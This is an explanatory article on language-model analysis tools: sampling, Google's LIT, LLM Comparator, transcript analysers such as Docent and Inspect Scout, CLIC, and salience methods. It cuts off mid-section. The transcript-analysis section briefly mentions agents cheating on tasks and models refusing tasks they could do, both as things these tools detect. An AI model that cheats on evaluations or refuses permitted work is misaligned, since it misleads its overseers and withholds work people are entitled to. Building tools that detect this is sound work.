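# Language-Model Analysis Tools: What Dataset-Level and After-the-Fact Analysis Can Explain About Text Generation

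## How a language model writes, and when it can be analysed

Language-model analysis tools are programs for studying why a language model writes what it does. Some, such as Google's Language Interpretability Tool (LIT), show a model's behaviour across a whole dataset. Others trace a single finished answer back to the words of the prompt, and a few record the model's calculations as it generates the answer. Most run after the text is complete, and how much of the process they can recover then depends on how the model produces text.

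Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it by assigning a probability to every possible next word. Models actually read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, most tokens roughly match words, but text in other languages is split more finely. The German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy, for example, has 12 words but 27 tokens. A model's vocabulary, the full list of tokens it can produce, typically has tens of thousands of entries.

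### From text to probabilities

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers and updates that list layer by layer. The list at any point in this process is called a hidden state. Attention lets one position use information from other positions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how each attention head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, gathers information from them according to those weights, and adds the result to the hidden state at the current position.

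After the last layer, the model compares the final hidden state with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. This gives one score per token, the logit. Logits can be any real numbers, positive or negative, so they need converting before anyone can read them as probabilities. The softmax function does this by exponentiating each logit z and dividing by the total:

p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

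A forward pass is the whole calculation from input tokens to probabilities. It produces a distribution over the entire vocabulary. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, warns against describing this result as a prediction of the "best" next word, since a separate rule picks the word from the distribution. Explaining why a model wrote something therefore means explaining both why the probabilities came out as they did and how the software picked from them.

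### The loop

Producing text, or decoding, means repeating one step:

1. The model runs a forward pass on the prompt and everything written so far.
2. The softmax gives a probability for each possible next token.
3. The sampler, the rule for picking, selects one token.
4. The software appends that token to the text, and the cycle starts again until the sampler selects a special end token or the text reaches a length limit.

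Models that work this way are autoregressive, because each output becomes part of the next input. If x is the prompt and y the output, the probability the model gives to the whole output is a product of the probabilities at each step:

p(y | x) = ∏_t p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

If an output has two tokens with probabilities 0.50 and 0.40, its probability is 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20. Such products shrink quickly as outputs get longer, so software usually adds the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The logarithm of a token's probability is called its log-probability, or "logprob". A token with probability 0.50 has a logprob of about −0.69.

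The formula also shows why early choices matter. Each factor depends on the tokens before it, so a different third token changes the distribution at the fourth step and potentially everything after it. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) describes generation as a walk down a branching tree in which each token selects a path.

Not all text is generated strictly one token at a time. Speculative decoding, covered in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), speeds up generation by drafting several tokens with little compute and having the large model check them in parallel. Diffusion language models differ more, because they learn to restore hidden tokens anywhere in a passage instead of predicting the next one. Autoregressive models remain the most common kind, and most tools for analysing generation assume one.

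### Picking a token

Suppose the text so far is "After lunch she made a pot of" and only four tokens can come next: "tea" with probability 0.50, "coffee" with 0.30, "soup" with 0.15 and "glue" with 0.05.

Greedy choice always takes the most probable token, here "tea". The alternative is to draw a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at a line of length 1, cut into pieces as long as each token's probability. "Tea" covers the stretch from 0 to 0.50, "coffee" from 0.50 to 0.80, and so on, so a random number of 0.62 gives "coffee". The model sets the lengths of the pieces, and the throw itself uses no information about language.

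Both rules have problems in their plain form. Greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive. Pure random drawing can pick implausible tokens, because a real vocabulary has a huge number of unlikely tokens and their small probabilities add up. In Aboulalaâ's example, the implausible tokens hold 3% of the probability at each step, so the chance of drawing at least one over 500 tokens is practically 1. All the text after it has to continue from that mistake. Most samplers in use are compromises between the two rules.

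Dividing every logit by a temperature T before the softmax sharpens or flattens the distribution. Since exp(z/T) equals exp(z) raised to the power 1/T, this is the same as raising each probability to that power and rescaling so they add up to 1. At T = 0.5 the power is 2. Squaring the four toy probabilities gives 0.25, 0.09, 0.0225 and 0.0025, which add up to 0.365. Dividing each by that total gives about 0.68, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.01. The random number 0.62, which gave "coffee" before, now gives "tea".

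Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities and draws one. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the group's size varies from step to step. Beam search extends several partial texts at once and keeps the ones with the highest total probability.

| Rule | tea | coffee | soup | glue |
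|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (T = 1) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0 |

Temperature alone never rules a token out. Even at 0.5, "glue" keeps a probability of a little under 1%. That is one reason people combine temperature with top-k or top-p, and the order in which they apply them matters. If they apply a temperature of 0.5 first, "tea" and "coffee" together hold 93% of the probability, so a top-p cut at 0.9 removes "soup". If they make the cut first, "soup" survives and has a probability of about 6% after the temperature is applied. Temperature is usually applied first.

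Beam search is missing from the table because it compares whole sequences. Suppose the best continuation after "tea" has probability 0.40, and the best one after "coffee" has 0.90. Greedy choice picks "tea" and produces a two-token text with probability 0.20. A beam search that keeps two candidates finds the "coffee" text, which has probability 0.27. Beam search works well for translation, where the input largely determines the output. In open-ended writing, the most probable text is often dull or repetitive, and Aboulalaâ reports that conversational systems have largely abandoned beam search.

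Sources disagree on how common greedy choice is. The textbook chapter *Large Language Models*, from an earlier draft of Jurafsky and Martin's book, says people don't use it with large models in practice. Wang and colleagues call it widely used and cite Google's technical report on its Gemini models. Both are probably right about different settings, since a test benefits from a rule that gives the same answer every time and a chatbot mostly doesn't.

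The sampler's effect also depends on the model. Yang and colleagues estimated the effective number of plausible next tokens in Llama-2 and Llama-3 models before and after training to follow instructions and human preferences. This training cut the number by a factor of roughly 2 to 5 overall, and by as much as a factor of ten at the start of an answer, from 12 to 1.2 in one case. With so few plausible tokens at each step, top-k and top-p have little left to remove.

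### Running a fixed text through the model

A model can also process a text without choosing any of its tokens. This is called teacher forcing, and it comes from training. The model predicts the next token, but the training software continues with the correct text whatever the prediction was, so a wrong prediction for the fourth token doesn't affect the input for the fifth.

Transformers can predict the next token at every position of an existing text at once. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) explains that the model receives the entire sequence together, and a mask on the attention blocks each position from using later tokens. So the prediction at position 50 depends only on the first 49 tokens. Researchers use the same procedure for testing. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026), teacher forcing means joining a question to a fixed answer and reading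 the model's prediction at every position of the answer in a single forward pass.

Replay is teacher forcing with a text that the model itself produced earlier. If the sampler picked "coffee" in the toy example, replay recomputes the distribution at that position, where "tea" still has 0.50 and "coffee" 0.30, then feeds in "coffee" and moves to the next position. The sampler isn't used, because every token is already fixed. *Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023) describes a software library of the same name for analysing text generation, which can work this way. The library normally generates a text and then analyses it step by step, but it skips the generation if a user supplies a text.

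### Many examples, one output, or an output in progress

Analysts can look at a model's behaviour across many examples. Sarti and colleagues used a model to translate 49 short Turkish sentences about occupations into English. The Turkish pronoun has no gender, and the model wrote "she" in only 5 of the 49 translations, a pattern that a single translation with "he" would barely have suggested.

Analysts can also ask which parts of the input a single finished output depended on. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024) calls an explanation of a single case local and an explanation that holds across the data global, and notes that many local explanations can be combined into a global one.

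The remaining option is to analyse one output while the model is generating it, by recording the probabilities or hidden states at each step and perhaps intervening. Unlike the other options, this lets analysts see the distribution before the sampler picks a token, when they can still change the pick and therefore the rest of the text.

Researchers use "post-hoc" in two senses that differ in timing. Calderon and Reichart use it for methods that produce an explanation after the prediction. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) defines the term more broadly, to cover any explanation computed after the model is trained. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) also uses the broader sense and contrasts post-hoc with "intrinsic", meaning that the designers built the model to be interpretable. This distinction matters in practice, according to the survey, because legal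 proceedings may call for an explanation of a model that is already in use.

A tool or model can be post-hoc in one sense but not the other. TokenScope, which Esmaeili (2026) presents as going beyond "post-hoc inspection", displays token probabilities during generation. But it does so for ordinary models that are already trained, so it is still post-hoc in the wider sense. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained Steerling-8B from the outset to route its predictions partly through human-readable concepts, so its explanations are intrinsic. Yet a user can ask for the explanation of a group of tokens after the model has written them, which is post-hoc in the narrower sense. From here on, "post-hoc" by itself means "after the output is complete", and the wider sense is written out as "applied to an already trained model".

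### Measuring a choice and explaining it

A tool can measure how probable a token was without explaining what made it probable. Inseq separates these two tasks, with one group of functions for extracting quantities such as the probability of each token and another for estimating how much each earlier token influenced the result.

Many influence estimates use gradients. Here, a gradient measures how quickly the chosen token's score changes as the numbers representing an earlier token change slightly. A large gradient means the prediction is sensitive to that earlier token. A cruder method is to delete the earlier token and see how far the chosen token's probability falls.

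An example from Sarti and colleagues illustrates each kind of answer. A translation model turned "The teacher loses her job" into the Dutch "De leraar verliest zijn baan", which makes the teacher a man. The model gave "zijn" ("his") a probability of 0.65, so the error was not an unlikely random choice during sampling, but that figure doesn't show what caused it. The influence scores for "zijn" were 0.21 for "her", 0.18 for "verliest" ("loses"), 0.13 for "leraar" ("male teacher") and 0.03 for the English "teacher". Sarti and colleagues point to the words already written in Dutch, including "leraar", as important to the mistake. That seems plausible, but the scores don't confirm it. The highest score is for "her", which should have pushed the model towards the right pronoun. The scores measure the strength of an influence but not its direction, so they are better for suggesting a hypothesis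 than for confirming one.

Measurements are also easy to over-interpret. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, treat uncertainty as the spread in a model's predictions and separate it from whether the answer is right. A model can put nearly all its probability on a false statement. The spread can be observed in several places, including the hidden states and the token probabilities, and these may not agree.

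Many models write out reasoning before or alongside an answer. This reasoning is a different kind of explanation from the ones examined here because it is itself more generated text. Madsen and colleagues point out that it may give a plausible reason unrelated to the computation that produced the answer.

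## Finding patterns across a dataset

Google released LIT in 2020 so that people could study a model's behaviour on a whole dataset and on single examples in one program. According to Tenney, Wexler and colleagues (2020) in *The Language Interpretability Tool*, some earlier programs computed only summary figures such as accuracy, and others explained only one prediction at a time. Switching between them, or adapting a method from research code, could take days. According to Google Research's launch announcement, *The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, LIT builds on the What-If Tool, an earlier Google program for testing classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) and models that predict numbers.

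### How LIT works

LIT, built by Google's PAIR research group, has a web browser display and a Python program that holds the models and data. The group's manual for programmers, *LIT Python API*, describes a dataset as a list of examples and a model as a function that takes examples and returns predictions. Each example is a record with named fields. In the manual's main illustration, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. One record contains the premise "Buffet and a la carte available.", the hypothesis "It has a buffet.", the correct label "entailment" and the genre "travel".

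All four fields are strings of characters, so the dataset also has a specification, or spec, that gives each field's type. The premise and hypothesis are typed as natural-language text, and the label as a category with three possible values. The types determine which operations LIT can apply to a field. For instance, scrambling the words of a premise can be a useful test, but doing the same to a label produces nonsense.

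To connect a model, a programmer writes a wrapper with three main functions. The function input_spec() lists the fields the model needs, output_spec() lists the fields it returns, and predict() takes a series of examples and returns a record of outputs for each. For the buffet example, predict() returns probabilities of 0.967 for entailment, 0.024 for neutral and 0.009 for contradiction. For a text generator, it normally returns a finished text.

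LIT treats a model and a dataset as compatible if the dataset has every field the model needs. The dataset can have extra fields. The model in the illustration never uses the genre, but an analyst can use it to compare the model's accuracy on travel writing with its accuracy on other genres.

Type matching also determines which modules LIT displays, such as a table of the data or a confusion matrix, which is a grid that counts predicted labels against correct ones. A module appears only if the current model and dataset supply the types it works with, so an analyst's findings depend a lot on how much the programmer chose to return. If a classifier's wrapper returns only probabilities, the user gets predictions, accuracy figures and a salience module, which scores how much each part of an input influenced the prediction. If the wrapper also returns gradients, the salience module can offer gradient-based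 methods too. If it returns hidden states or similar lists of numbers, LIT can plot the whole dataset as a cloud of points in which similar examples lie close together.

Separate Python components do the analysis. An interpreter takes a model and some examples and returns an analysis, such as a score for each input token. A generator is an interpreter that returns new examples, usually edited versions of the old ones. Metrics are summary figures such as accuracy. They were also a type of interpreter in the original design, but the developers made them a separate category in version 1.0, according to Google PAIR's *Releases*.

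Running the model is often the slow part, so LIT caches predictions. Several components can then use the same prediction without rerunning the model.

### Moving between the dataset and one example

According to Google PAIR's *UI Guide*, selecting examples in one LIT module also selects them in all the others. If a user clicks the false positives in a confusion matrix, for example, the metrics table calculates its figures for those examples alone. Users can save a selection as a named "slice", or have LIT split the data by a field and show metrics for each part. Modules that deal with single examples, such as the salience display, show the selection's primary example.

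Two further methods look for patterns that a user might not think to search for. The first runs a salience method on many examples and groups them by the words that received the most weight, combining many local explanations into a global one.

The other method is TCAV, which tests whether a concept matters to a model's predictions. In an example from Google PAIR's *Components and Features*, the user selects all the film reviews that mention acting, actors or actresses. LIT trains a simple classifier to distinguish the model's internal representations of these reviews from those of randomly chosen ones, which gives a direction that represents "acting" inside the model. LIT then calculates the share of reviews for which a small step in that direction would raise the score for a positive verdict. The share is about 0.9, higher than for random concepts, so the concept seems to push this model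 towards positive verdicts.

The comparison with random concepts is essential because any group of examples, even a random one, yields a direction. LIT repeats the procedure 15 times with the chosen concept and 15 times with random groups, and rejects the result if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two sets of scores.

### Three investigations

In their 2020 paper, Tenney and colleagues used LIT for three investigations. In the first, they tested how well a sentiment classifier handles negation. The model was BERT, a Google language model, which they had trained further to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They searched the test data and found 56 examples containing the word "not", and the metrics table showed that the model had classified all of them correctly.

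A perfect score on 56 examples is limited evidence, because a model that got 5% of such sentences wrong would still have about a 6% chance of getting 56 random ones right. The classifier might also have been using other words in the reviews and ignoring "not". To check this, the researchers picked one negative review, "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie." Salience maps suggested that "not" and "ultimate" were important to the prediction. Deleting "not" made the prediction strongly positive. Changing "ultimate" to "worst" instead made it mildly positive, which is about right for a film that is "not the worst".

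Edited inputs like these are called counterfactual inputs. They can provide better evidence than the salience map because the analyst changes one thing and observes the result. But the two edits were made to a single sentence, so they show only that "not" made a difference there. The other 55 examples would need their own edits.

In the second investigation, the researchers looked for gender bias in a coreference model, which identifies the person or thing a pronoun refers to. They used Winogender, a set of test sentences that each contain a pronoun, an occupation such as "technician" and another participant such as "customer". They selected the sentences in which the pronoun refers to the worker and the occupation is one where fewer than 25% of US workers are women. The model resolved male pronouns correctly 83% of the time and female pronouns 37.5% of the time.

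That gap would have been hard to find without slicing. If the two groups were the same size, the overall accuracy would be about 60%, which would suggest a generally weak model without showing that the errors depend on gender. But finer slices contain fewer examples. A score of 37.5% could mean 3 correct answers out of 8 or 300 out of 800, and only the second would be strong evidence by itself.

The third investigation, the closest to text generation, examined news summaries written by T5, a model Google developed for tasks that turn one text into another. The researchers plotted every summary's ROUGE score, a measure of how much its wording overlaps with a reference summary, and picked one with a middling score. It contained the garbled phrase "alastair cook was replaces as captain by former captain". LIT's display showed that T5 had given the token "by" a probability of 28.7%, which the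 researchers considered high.

Tenney and colleagues then searched the training data for the 25 examples most similar to this one, according to the model's internal representations. The word "captain" appeared 34 times in these examples, "former" 16 times, and "replaced by" 3 times. They conclude that the training data may have given the model a strong tendency towards the wrong phrase.

This is only a plausible hypothesis. The search looks for examples similar to an article about a cricket captain, so it would probably find the word "captain" many times whether or not those examples caused the error. Comparing the results with those for similar articles that the model summarised correctly would help test the hypothesis. Retraining the model without the 25 examples would test it more directly, but would take far more computation than anything LIT does.

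### Generating counterfactual inputs

Editing sentences by hand is slow, so LIT has generators that can edit a whole selection or dataset at once. The simplest ones scramble the words or make fixed substitutions, such as "terrible" for "great". Back-translation paraphrases a text by translating it into another language and back. HotFlip uses gradients to look for the fewest token substitutions that change the model's prediction, and Ablation Flip tries to change it by dropping tokens.

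A paraphrase should leave a sentiment label unchanged, so a changed prediction suggests that the model is sensitive to wording that shouldn't matter. But replacing "good" with "terrible" should change the label, so, as Google PAIR points out, the user has to correct the label before adding the new example to the dataset. Otherwise LIT would count the model's correct predictions as errors.

When a user edits an example, LIT keeps the original and creates a new example, recording which one it came from so the user can compare the two side by side.

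### What LIT offers for generated text

A wrapper for a text generator can return a single output or several candidates with scores, such as those from beam search. LIT can display these and highlight where they differ from a reference text. If the wrapper returns the probability of each token, LIT shows those too. The model can also score texts that the user supplies, producing "reference scores" in LIT's terminology. With these, a user can check how probable a correct summary was under the model, even if the model wrote something else.

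Google PAIR describes LIT's support for generation as less mature than its support for classification, and the tool's features reflect this. HotFlip and Ablation Flip need a model that outputs a category or a number, as does LIME, a salience method that repeatedly removes parts of an input and observes how the prediction changes. The standard metric for generated text is BLEU, which, like ROUGE, measures overlap with a reference text. This works reasonably well for translation, but two good answers to an open question may share very few words. LIT has since added Sequence Salience, a module for tracing parts of an output to earlier tokens.

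When an analyst has a model's outputs but can't run the model, LIT's StaticPredictions class can look up each example's stored output in a table instead. The user can still browse the data and use the visualisations, but can't test counterfactual inputs, because the table has no entry for a newly edited sentence. LIME doesn't work either, since it also queries the model on new inputs. In the negation study, the researchers could have used StaticPredictions to find the 56 examples and their perfect score, but not to see the effect of deleting "not".

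### Size limits and present state

In 2020, LIT's display could handle about 10,000 examples at once. The current guidance in Google PAIR's *Frequently Asked Questions* is 10,000 to 100,000, depending on the speed of the server and the user's computer. LIT needs predictions for the entire dataset when the display loads, and computing them can take a long time with a large model. Users can compute the predictions before starting the server or load only a sample of the data.

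This requirement is much heavier for text generators than for classifiers. A classifier needs roughly one forward pass per example, so 10,000 examples take about 10,000 passes. If a generator writes 500 tokens per example, one at a time, the same dataset takes 5 million decoding steps.

LIT now supports images and tables as well as language, so its developers changed the "L" from "Language" to "Learning" in version 0.5, which they announced on Google PAIR's *lit-annoucements* mailing list on 6 December 2022. The newest release is Google's *lit-nlp 1.3.1* (2024), from 20 December of that year. Google PAIR's project page, *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, still describes a research project under active development by a small team, but almost two years without a release suggests that the work has slowed.

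Other developers have made LIT easier to use with current research methods. TransformerLens, a software library for studying the internal calculations of transformers, has a ready-made wrapper for LIT. According to its 2026 documentation page, *transformer_lens.lit.model module*, the wrapper returns the most probable next tokens (ten by default), attention patterns, gradients and hidden states, so a researcher can use most of LIT's modules without writing the three functions. The default maximum is 512 tokens per text, and a modern chatbot's output is often longer.

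The wrapper, TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.lit package*, also includes a dataset for pairs of prompts and completions, and another that fills in a template to make prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a book to", where the right continuation is "John". Because only the names, places and objects vary, an analyst can check whether a model handles the pattern in general or only with certain names.

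### Answers without a correct label

LIT's metrics require something to compare an output with. A film review has a correct label and a news article may have a reference summary, but a request to write a polite email has many good answers. Chatbot developers have therefore turned to comparing one model's answer with another's, often with a third language model as the judge.

*LLM Comparator* (Kahng, Wexler and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google tool for making sense of such judgements. The team talked to more than 20 people at the company before and during the tool's development, and found that developers usually loaded the results into spreadsheets, which are bad for reading long texts, and used other programs for the statistics. A developer might learn that a new model had won 56% of its comparisons and have no easy way to find out why.

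The judging model, or rater, receives a prompt and the two answers, A and B, then picks a verdict from a scale and writes a short rationale. "A is much better" scores 1.5, "A is better" scores 1.0, and verdicts for B score negative, down to −1.5. Because the rater's verdicts vary, developers often run it several times and average the scores. A wins if the average is above 0.3, B wins if it is below −0.3, and anything in between is a tie. For example, scores of 1.0, 1.0 and −1.0 average 0.33, so A wins even though one verdict favoured B.

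A prompt set contains a few hundred to a few thousand prompts, typically with categories such as coding or email writing. LLM Comparator shows the win rate for each category, much as LIT shows accuracy for each slice. To help explain the results, it also groups the rationales:

1. A language model condenses the rationales for each prompt into bullet points.
2. Another language model reads a sample of the bullet points and proposes labels for common themes, such as "is more concise".
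3. The software converts every bullet point and label into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and assigns a bullet point to each label that is similar enough.
4. The display counts how often each theme appears in verdicts for A and in verdicts for B.

If "is more concise" appears mostly in verdicts for B, the user may suspect that B writes shorter answers and can check by counting words. For other questions, the tool lists phrases that are much more common in one model's answers. In one illustration, A wrote "Here's an example" 150 times and B only 3 times. Users can also write small functions, for example to find answers that contain bulleted lists.

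These checks matter because the clusters summarise the reasons the rater gave, which may not be what determined its verdicts, let alone what made the two models write differently. The phrase counts and custom functions avoid this problem because they work directly on the answers.

Berry (2026), in *LLMbench*, objects to this style of analysis from the standpoint of the humanities. He argues that tools such as LLM Comparator use texts as evidence about models, and that their charts leave out what any particular text is like. His own program shows two answers side by side for close reading and annotation. The criticism is fair to the charts but less fair to LLM Comparator as a whole, which has a table of individual answers beside them.

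### Searching long transcripts

The next difficulty is the length of agent transcripts. An agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps using tools, such as a web browser or a command line. A transcript of one attempt can have hundreds of thousands of tokens, as Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts* notes, so reading even a small sample takes days.

The UK's AI Security Institute tests agents and usually reports the share of attempts that succeed. Its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* explains that this figure is useful but can hide important differences when used alone. An agent may fail because it lacks the ability, it refuses the task or the test environment is broken, and all three count as failures. The institute's tests produce thousands of transcripts, each equivalent to dozens of pages.

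Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, uses language models to read the dataset. The user writes a rubric that describes in ordinary language what to look for. Transluce's *Search and clustering* gives the example of an analyst who selects all failed attempts, searches them for problems with the environment and groups the results to find the most common problems.

Transluce's *Analysis Plans* splits the process into two steps. First, a language model reads each transcript separately and answers a question about it, such as whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist and why. Then a second step groups all the answers by cause. LIT also analyses each example and then summarises the set, but it can compare a prediction with a known label, whereas Docent relies on a model's judgement in both steps.

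Inspect Scout, from the AI Security Institute, works in a similar way and can process thousands of transcripts in parallel. Its "scanners" are functions that each look for one thing. A refusal scanner, for instance, finds cases where a model declined a task it might have been able to do. Arize's Phoenix, an open-source program for recording and evaluating applications built on language models, similarly lets developers search what their products have done.

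The judging model's errors matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 50 out of 5,000 transcripts contain a certain kind of cheating, and the judge detects 90% of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It will flag 45 real cases and 99 false ones, so fewer than a third of its findings will be correct. An analyst who looks only at the total will conclude that cheating is almost three times as common as it is, but will quickly notice the problem after reading a few dozen of the flagged transcripts.

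### Comparing models by their habits

Researchers can also compare models without a judge, by counting words. *Token Signatures of Code* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes CLIC, a system that looks for differences in how language models write code. Ten models from OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic wrote Python programs for 22 machine-learning competitions. Each model wrote 1,000 programs per competition, and the researchers then repeated the whole exercise, for a total of 440,000 programs. The "tokens" in the title are whole words in the code rather than the pieces of words that language models process.

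To compare two models, CLIC counts how often each of the 500 most common words appears in each program. It then trains a decision tree on these counts to predict which model wrote a program. A decision tree classifies programs through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a word appears at least once. CLIC measures the tree's accuracy on programs not used in training. An accuracy near 50% means that this method cannot distinguish the two models.

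High accuracy can come from one peculiar word or from hundreds of small differences. To separate these cases, CLIC removes the most useful word, trains a new tree, and repeats this until few or no words are left. It adds up how far each tree's accuracy is from chance:

robustness = Σ_s |accuracy(s) − 0.5|

Here s is the number of words removed so far. With 500 removals, the maximum robustness is 250. Robustness was 192.49 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, which corresponds to an average accuracy of about 88% over 500 removals. It was 1.11 for two runs of GPT-4o. Another measure, concentration, shows whether a few words dominate at each stage or many contribute about equally.

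The most useful word for telling GPT-4o from GPT-5.2 was "exist_ok". Programmers use it when creating a folder, to avoid an error if the folder already exists. It appeared in 21,922 of 22,000 programs by GPT-5.2 and in 20 of 22,000 by GPT-4o. The researchers took this as a sign that GPT-5.2 is more careful about saving files, and looked for the commands that create folders. GPT-5.2 used them in 21,922 programs and GPT-4o in 25.

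The second count rules out the possibility that GPT-4o creates folders just as often but leaves out the option. It doesn't quite confirm that GPT-5.2 is more careful, though. "exist_ok" only ever appeared inside the commands that create folders, so for GPT-5.2 the two counts largely cover the same lines of code. Perhaps GPT-5.2 simply tends to put its results in a separate folder. Evidence of general carefulness would have to come from other behavior, such as checking that a file exists before reading it.

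In another comparison, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the word "print" about 22 times per program, far more often than OpenAI's o3. The researchers then added an instruction to Claude's prompt to keep printed output to a minimum and generated a new set of programs. The word became much rarer, but CLIC could still distinguish the new programs from the old ones after removing "print", with a robustness of 106.3, compared with 1.0 for two runs with the original prompt. The instruction had therefore changed other features of the programs as well. The new programs also still differed from o3's, with a robustness of 174.3.

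Temperature had much less effect than the prompt. The researchers generated programs at temperatures from 0.3 to 1, and CLIC could hardly distinguish one temperature from another. Its accuracy stayed around 50% for xAI's Grok 4 and below 65% for Claude. Temperature can change which token the sampler picks, but over thousands of programs it barely changed how often these two models used particular words.

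CLIC ignores word order and program structure, and it doesn't measure whether the code works. It also doesn't adjust for length, so a model that writes longer programs will seem to use many words more often.

### How practitioners use these tools

Kahng and colleagues observed six Google employees using LLM Comparator on their own results. All six had recent experience with automatic comparisons. They thought aloud during the sessions, which took about 45 minutes each.

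Two of the six participants spent much of their time reading individual answers. One started with the prompts where their own model had scored worst, and said this was necessary because the automatic rater isn't always right. They noticed that their model had answered a coding question with only code, while the other model had added explanations. Filtering by category turned up several similar cases, and a rationale cluster named "Provide clear explanations" contained far more verdicts favoring the other model. The second participant hid the scores and tried to predict them before looking, a sensible precaution against trusting the rater too much.

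Three other participants started from problems they already knew about. One searched for phrases like "I'm sorry" and "unfortunately", which often indicate a refusal, to see whether the model could have answered. Participants kept collections of such patterns and checked new models against them, the way programmers rerun old tests after changing their code.

More than 400 people used the tool in the first three months, for over 1,000 comparisons. But usage figures and observation don't measure how often users reach correct conclusions. To measure that, researchers would need to give people models with known differences and count how many of those differences they find.

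The evaluation of CLIC has the same gap. Three machine-learning scientists tried the system for a total of more than six hours and liked it, but all three had helped to define what it should do, and one had proposed the robustness measure. The researchers also presented CLIC to more than 40 scientists in a one-hour seminar. The 35 who filled in a questionnaire were positive too, but they had watched a demonstration rather than used the system for their own work. The critical comments are more informative. One scientist suggested correcting for the length of the code, and several noted that a person has to interpret a count of "print" before concluding that a model is verbose.

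### What only many examples can establish

A single output is one draw from a model's distribution, so it can show that a behaviour is possible but not how common it is. Someone who read one program by GPT-5.2 and noticed that it created a folder would have no reason to think this was typical. The 22,000 programs show that the model creates a folder more than 99% of the time on these tasks.

A single example is much more informative once the rates are known. "exist_ok" is over a thousand times as common in GPT-5.2's programs as in GPT-4o's. If one of these two models wrote a program containing "exist_ok", and both were equally likely beforehand, it was almost certainly GPT-5.2.

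Large samples also let researchers tell real differences between models from chance variation. Two programs by the same model will usually differ, so a reader who compares one program from each of two models can't know which differences come from the models and which from random sampling. CLIC solves this problem with repeated runs. Its classifier can't separate two runs of the same model, so its success in separating different models can't be due to sampling alone.

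Rates don't explain individual outputs. Claude's average of 22 uses of "print" doesn't show which words in the prompt, or in the code it had already written, led it to add a "print" on a particular line.

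## Tracing finished text back to the prompt

Salience methods, also called feature attribution methods, can help an analyst find out why a model wrote "print" on a particular line by scoring each earlier token's influence on that word. Tools usually display the scores as a heatmap over the text, with darker shading for higher scores.

### Scores from gradients

The analyst chooses a number to explain, f, which is usually the logit or log-probability of one output token. The model represents each earlier token i as an embedding, x_i. The gradient of f with respect to x_i has one entry for each number in the embedding, and gradient methods differ in how they combine those entries into a single score for the token.

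The gradient norm is the length of the gradient:

s_i = √( Σ_d (∂f/∂x_(i,d))² )

Here d runs over the numbers in the embedding. Gradient-dot-input multiplies each entry by the number it belongs to and adds up the results:

s_i = Σ_d x_(i,d) · ∂f/∂x_(i,d)

Suppose a token has the embedding (2, −1) and the gradient (0.3, 0.4). The gradient norm is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, and gradient-dot-input is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The norm is never negative, so it can't distinguish tokens that supported a choice from tokens that opposed it. Gradient-dot-input can be negative, but its positive and negative terms can cancel, leaving a token that mattered with a score near zero.

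Both methods can fail when the model's output has levelled off, a problem that *GrAInS* (2025) calls gradient saturation. For example, f(x) = 1 − (1 − x)² rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, but the curve is flat at x = 1, so for that input the gradient and both scores are 0.

Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′, often an embedding of all zeros, to the real input:

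s_i = Σ_d (x_(i,d) − x′_(i,d)) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_(i,d) dα

In the example, the average gradient between 0 and 1 is 1, so the score is 1. In general, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference in output between the real input and the baseline, a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral in steps. In this example, 5 steps give 0.8 and 20 steps give 0.95. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) points out that with a single step and a baseline of zeros, the method reduces to gradient-dot-input.

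Researchers disagree on whether the extra steps in integrated gradients are worth the computation. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) compared all three methods for measuring influence between the steps of a model's reasoning on maths problems. The methods gave similar results, and integrated gradients was only marginally better despite needing much more computation. *GrAInS*, which uses salience to decide how to steer a model, found integrated gradients the most reliable.

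### Scores from altered inputs

Occlusion hides one token at a time and measures how far the log-probability of the chosen output falls:

s_i = log p(y | x) − log p(y | x without token i)

Suppose a model gives "tea" a probability of 0.50 after "After lunch she made a pot of". If hiding "pot" lowers this to 0.05, "pot" scores log(0.50/0.05), or about 2.3. If hiding "lunch" lowers it only to 0.45, "lunch" scores about 0.1. This method needs no access to gradients, but it can miss a fact that the prompt states twice, because hiding either statement alone may change nothing.

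LIME hides many random combinations of tokens instead. It then fits a simple linear model to the results:

f ≈ b + Σ_i w_i z_i

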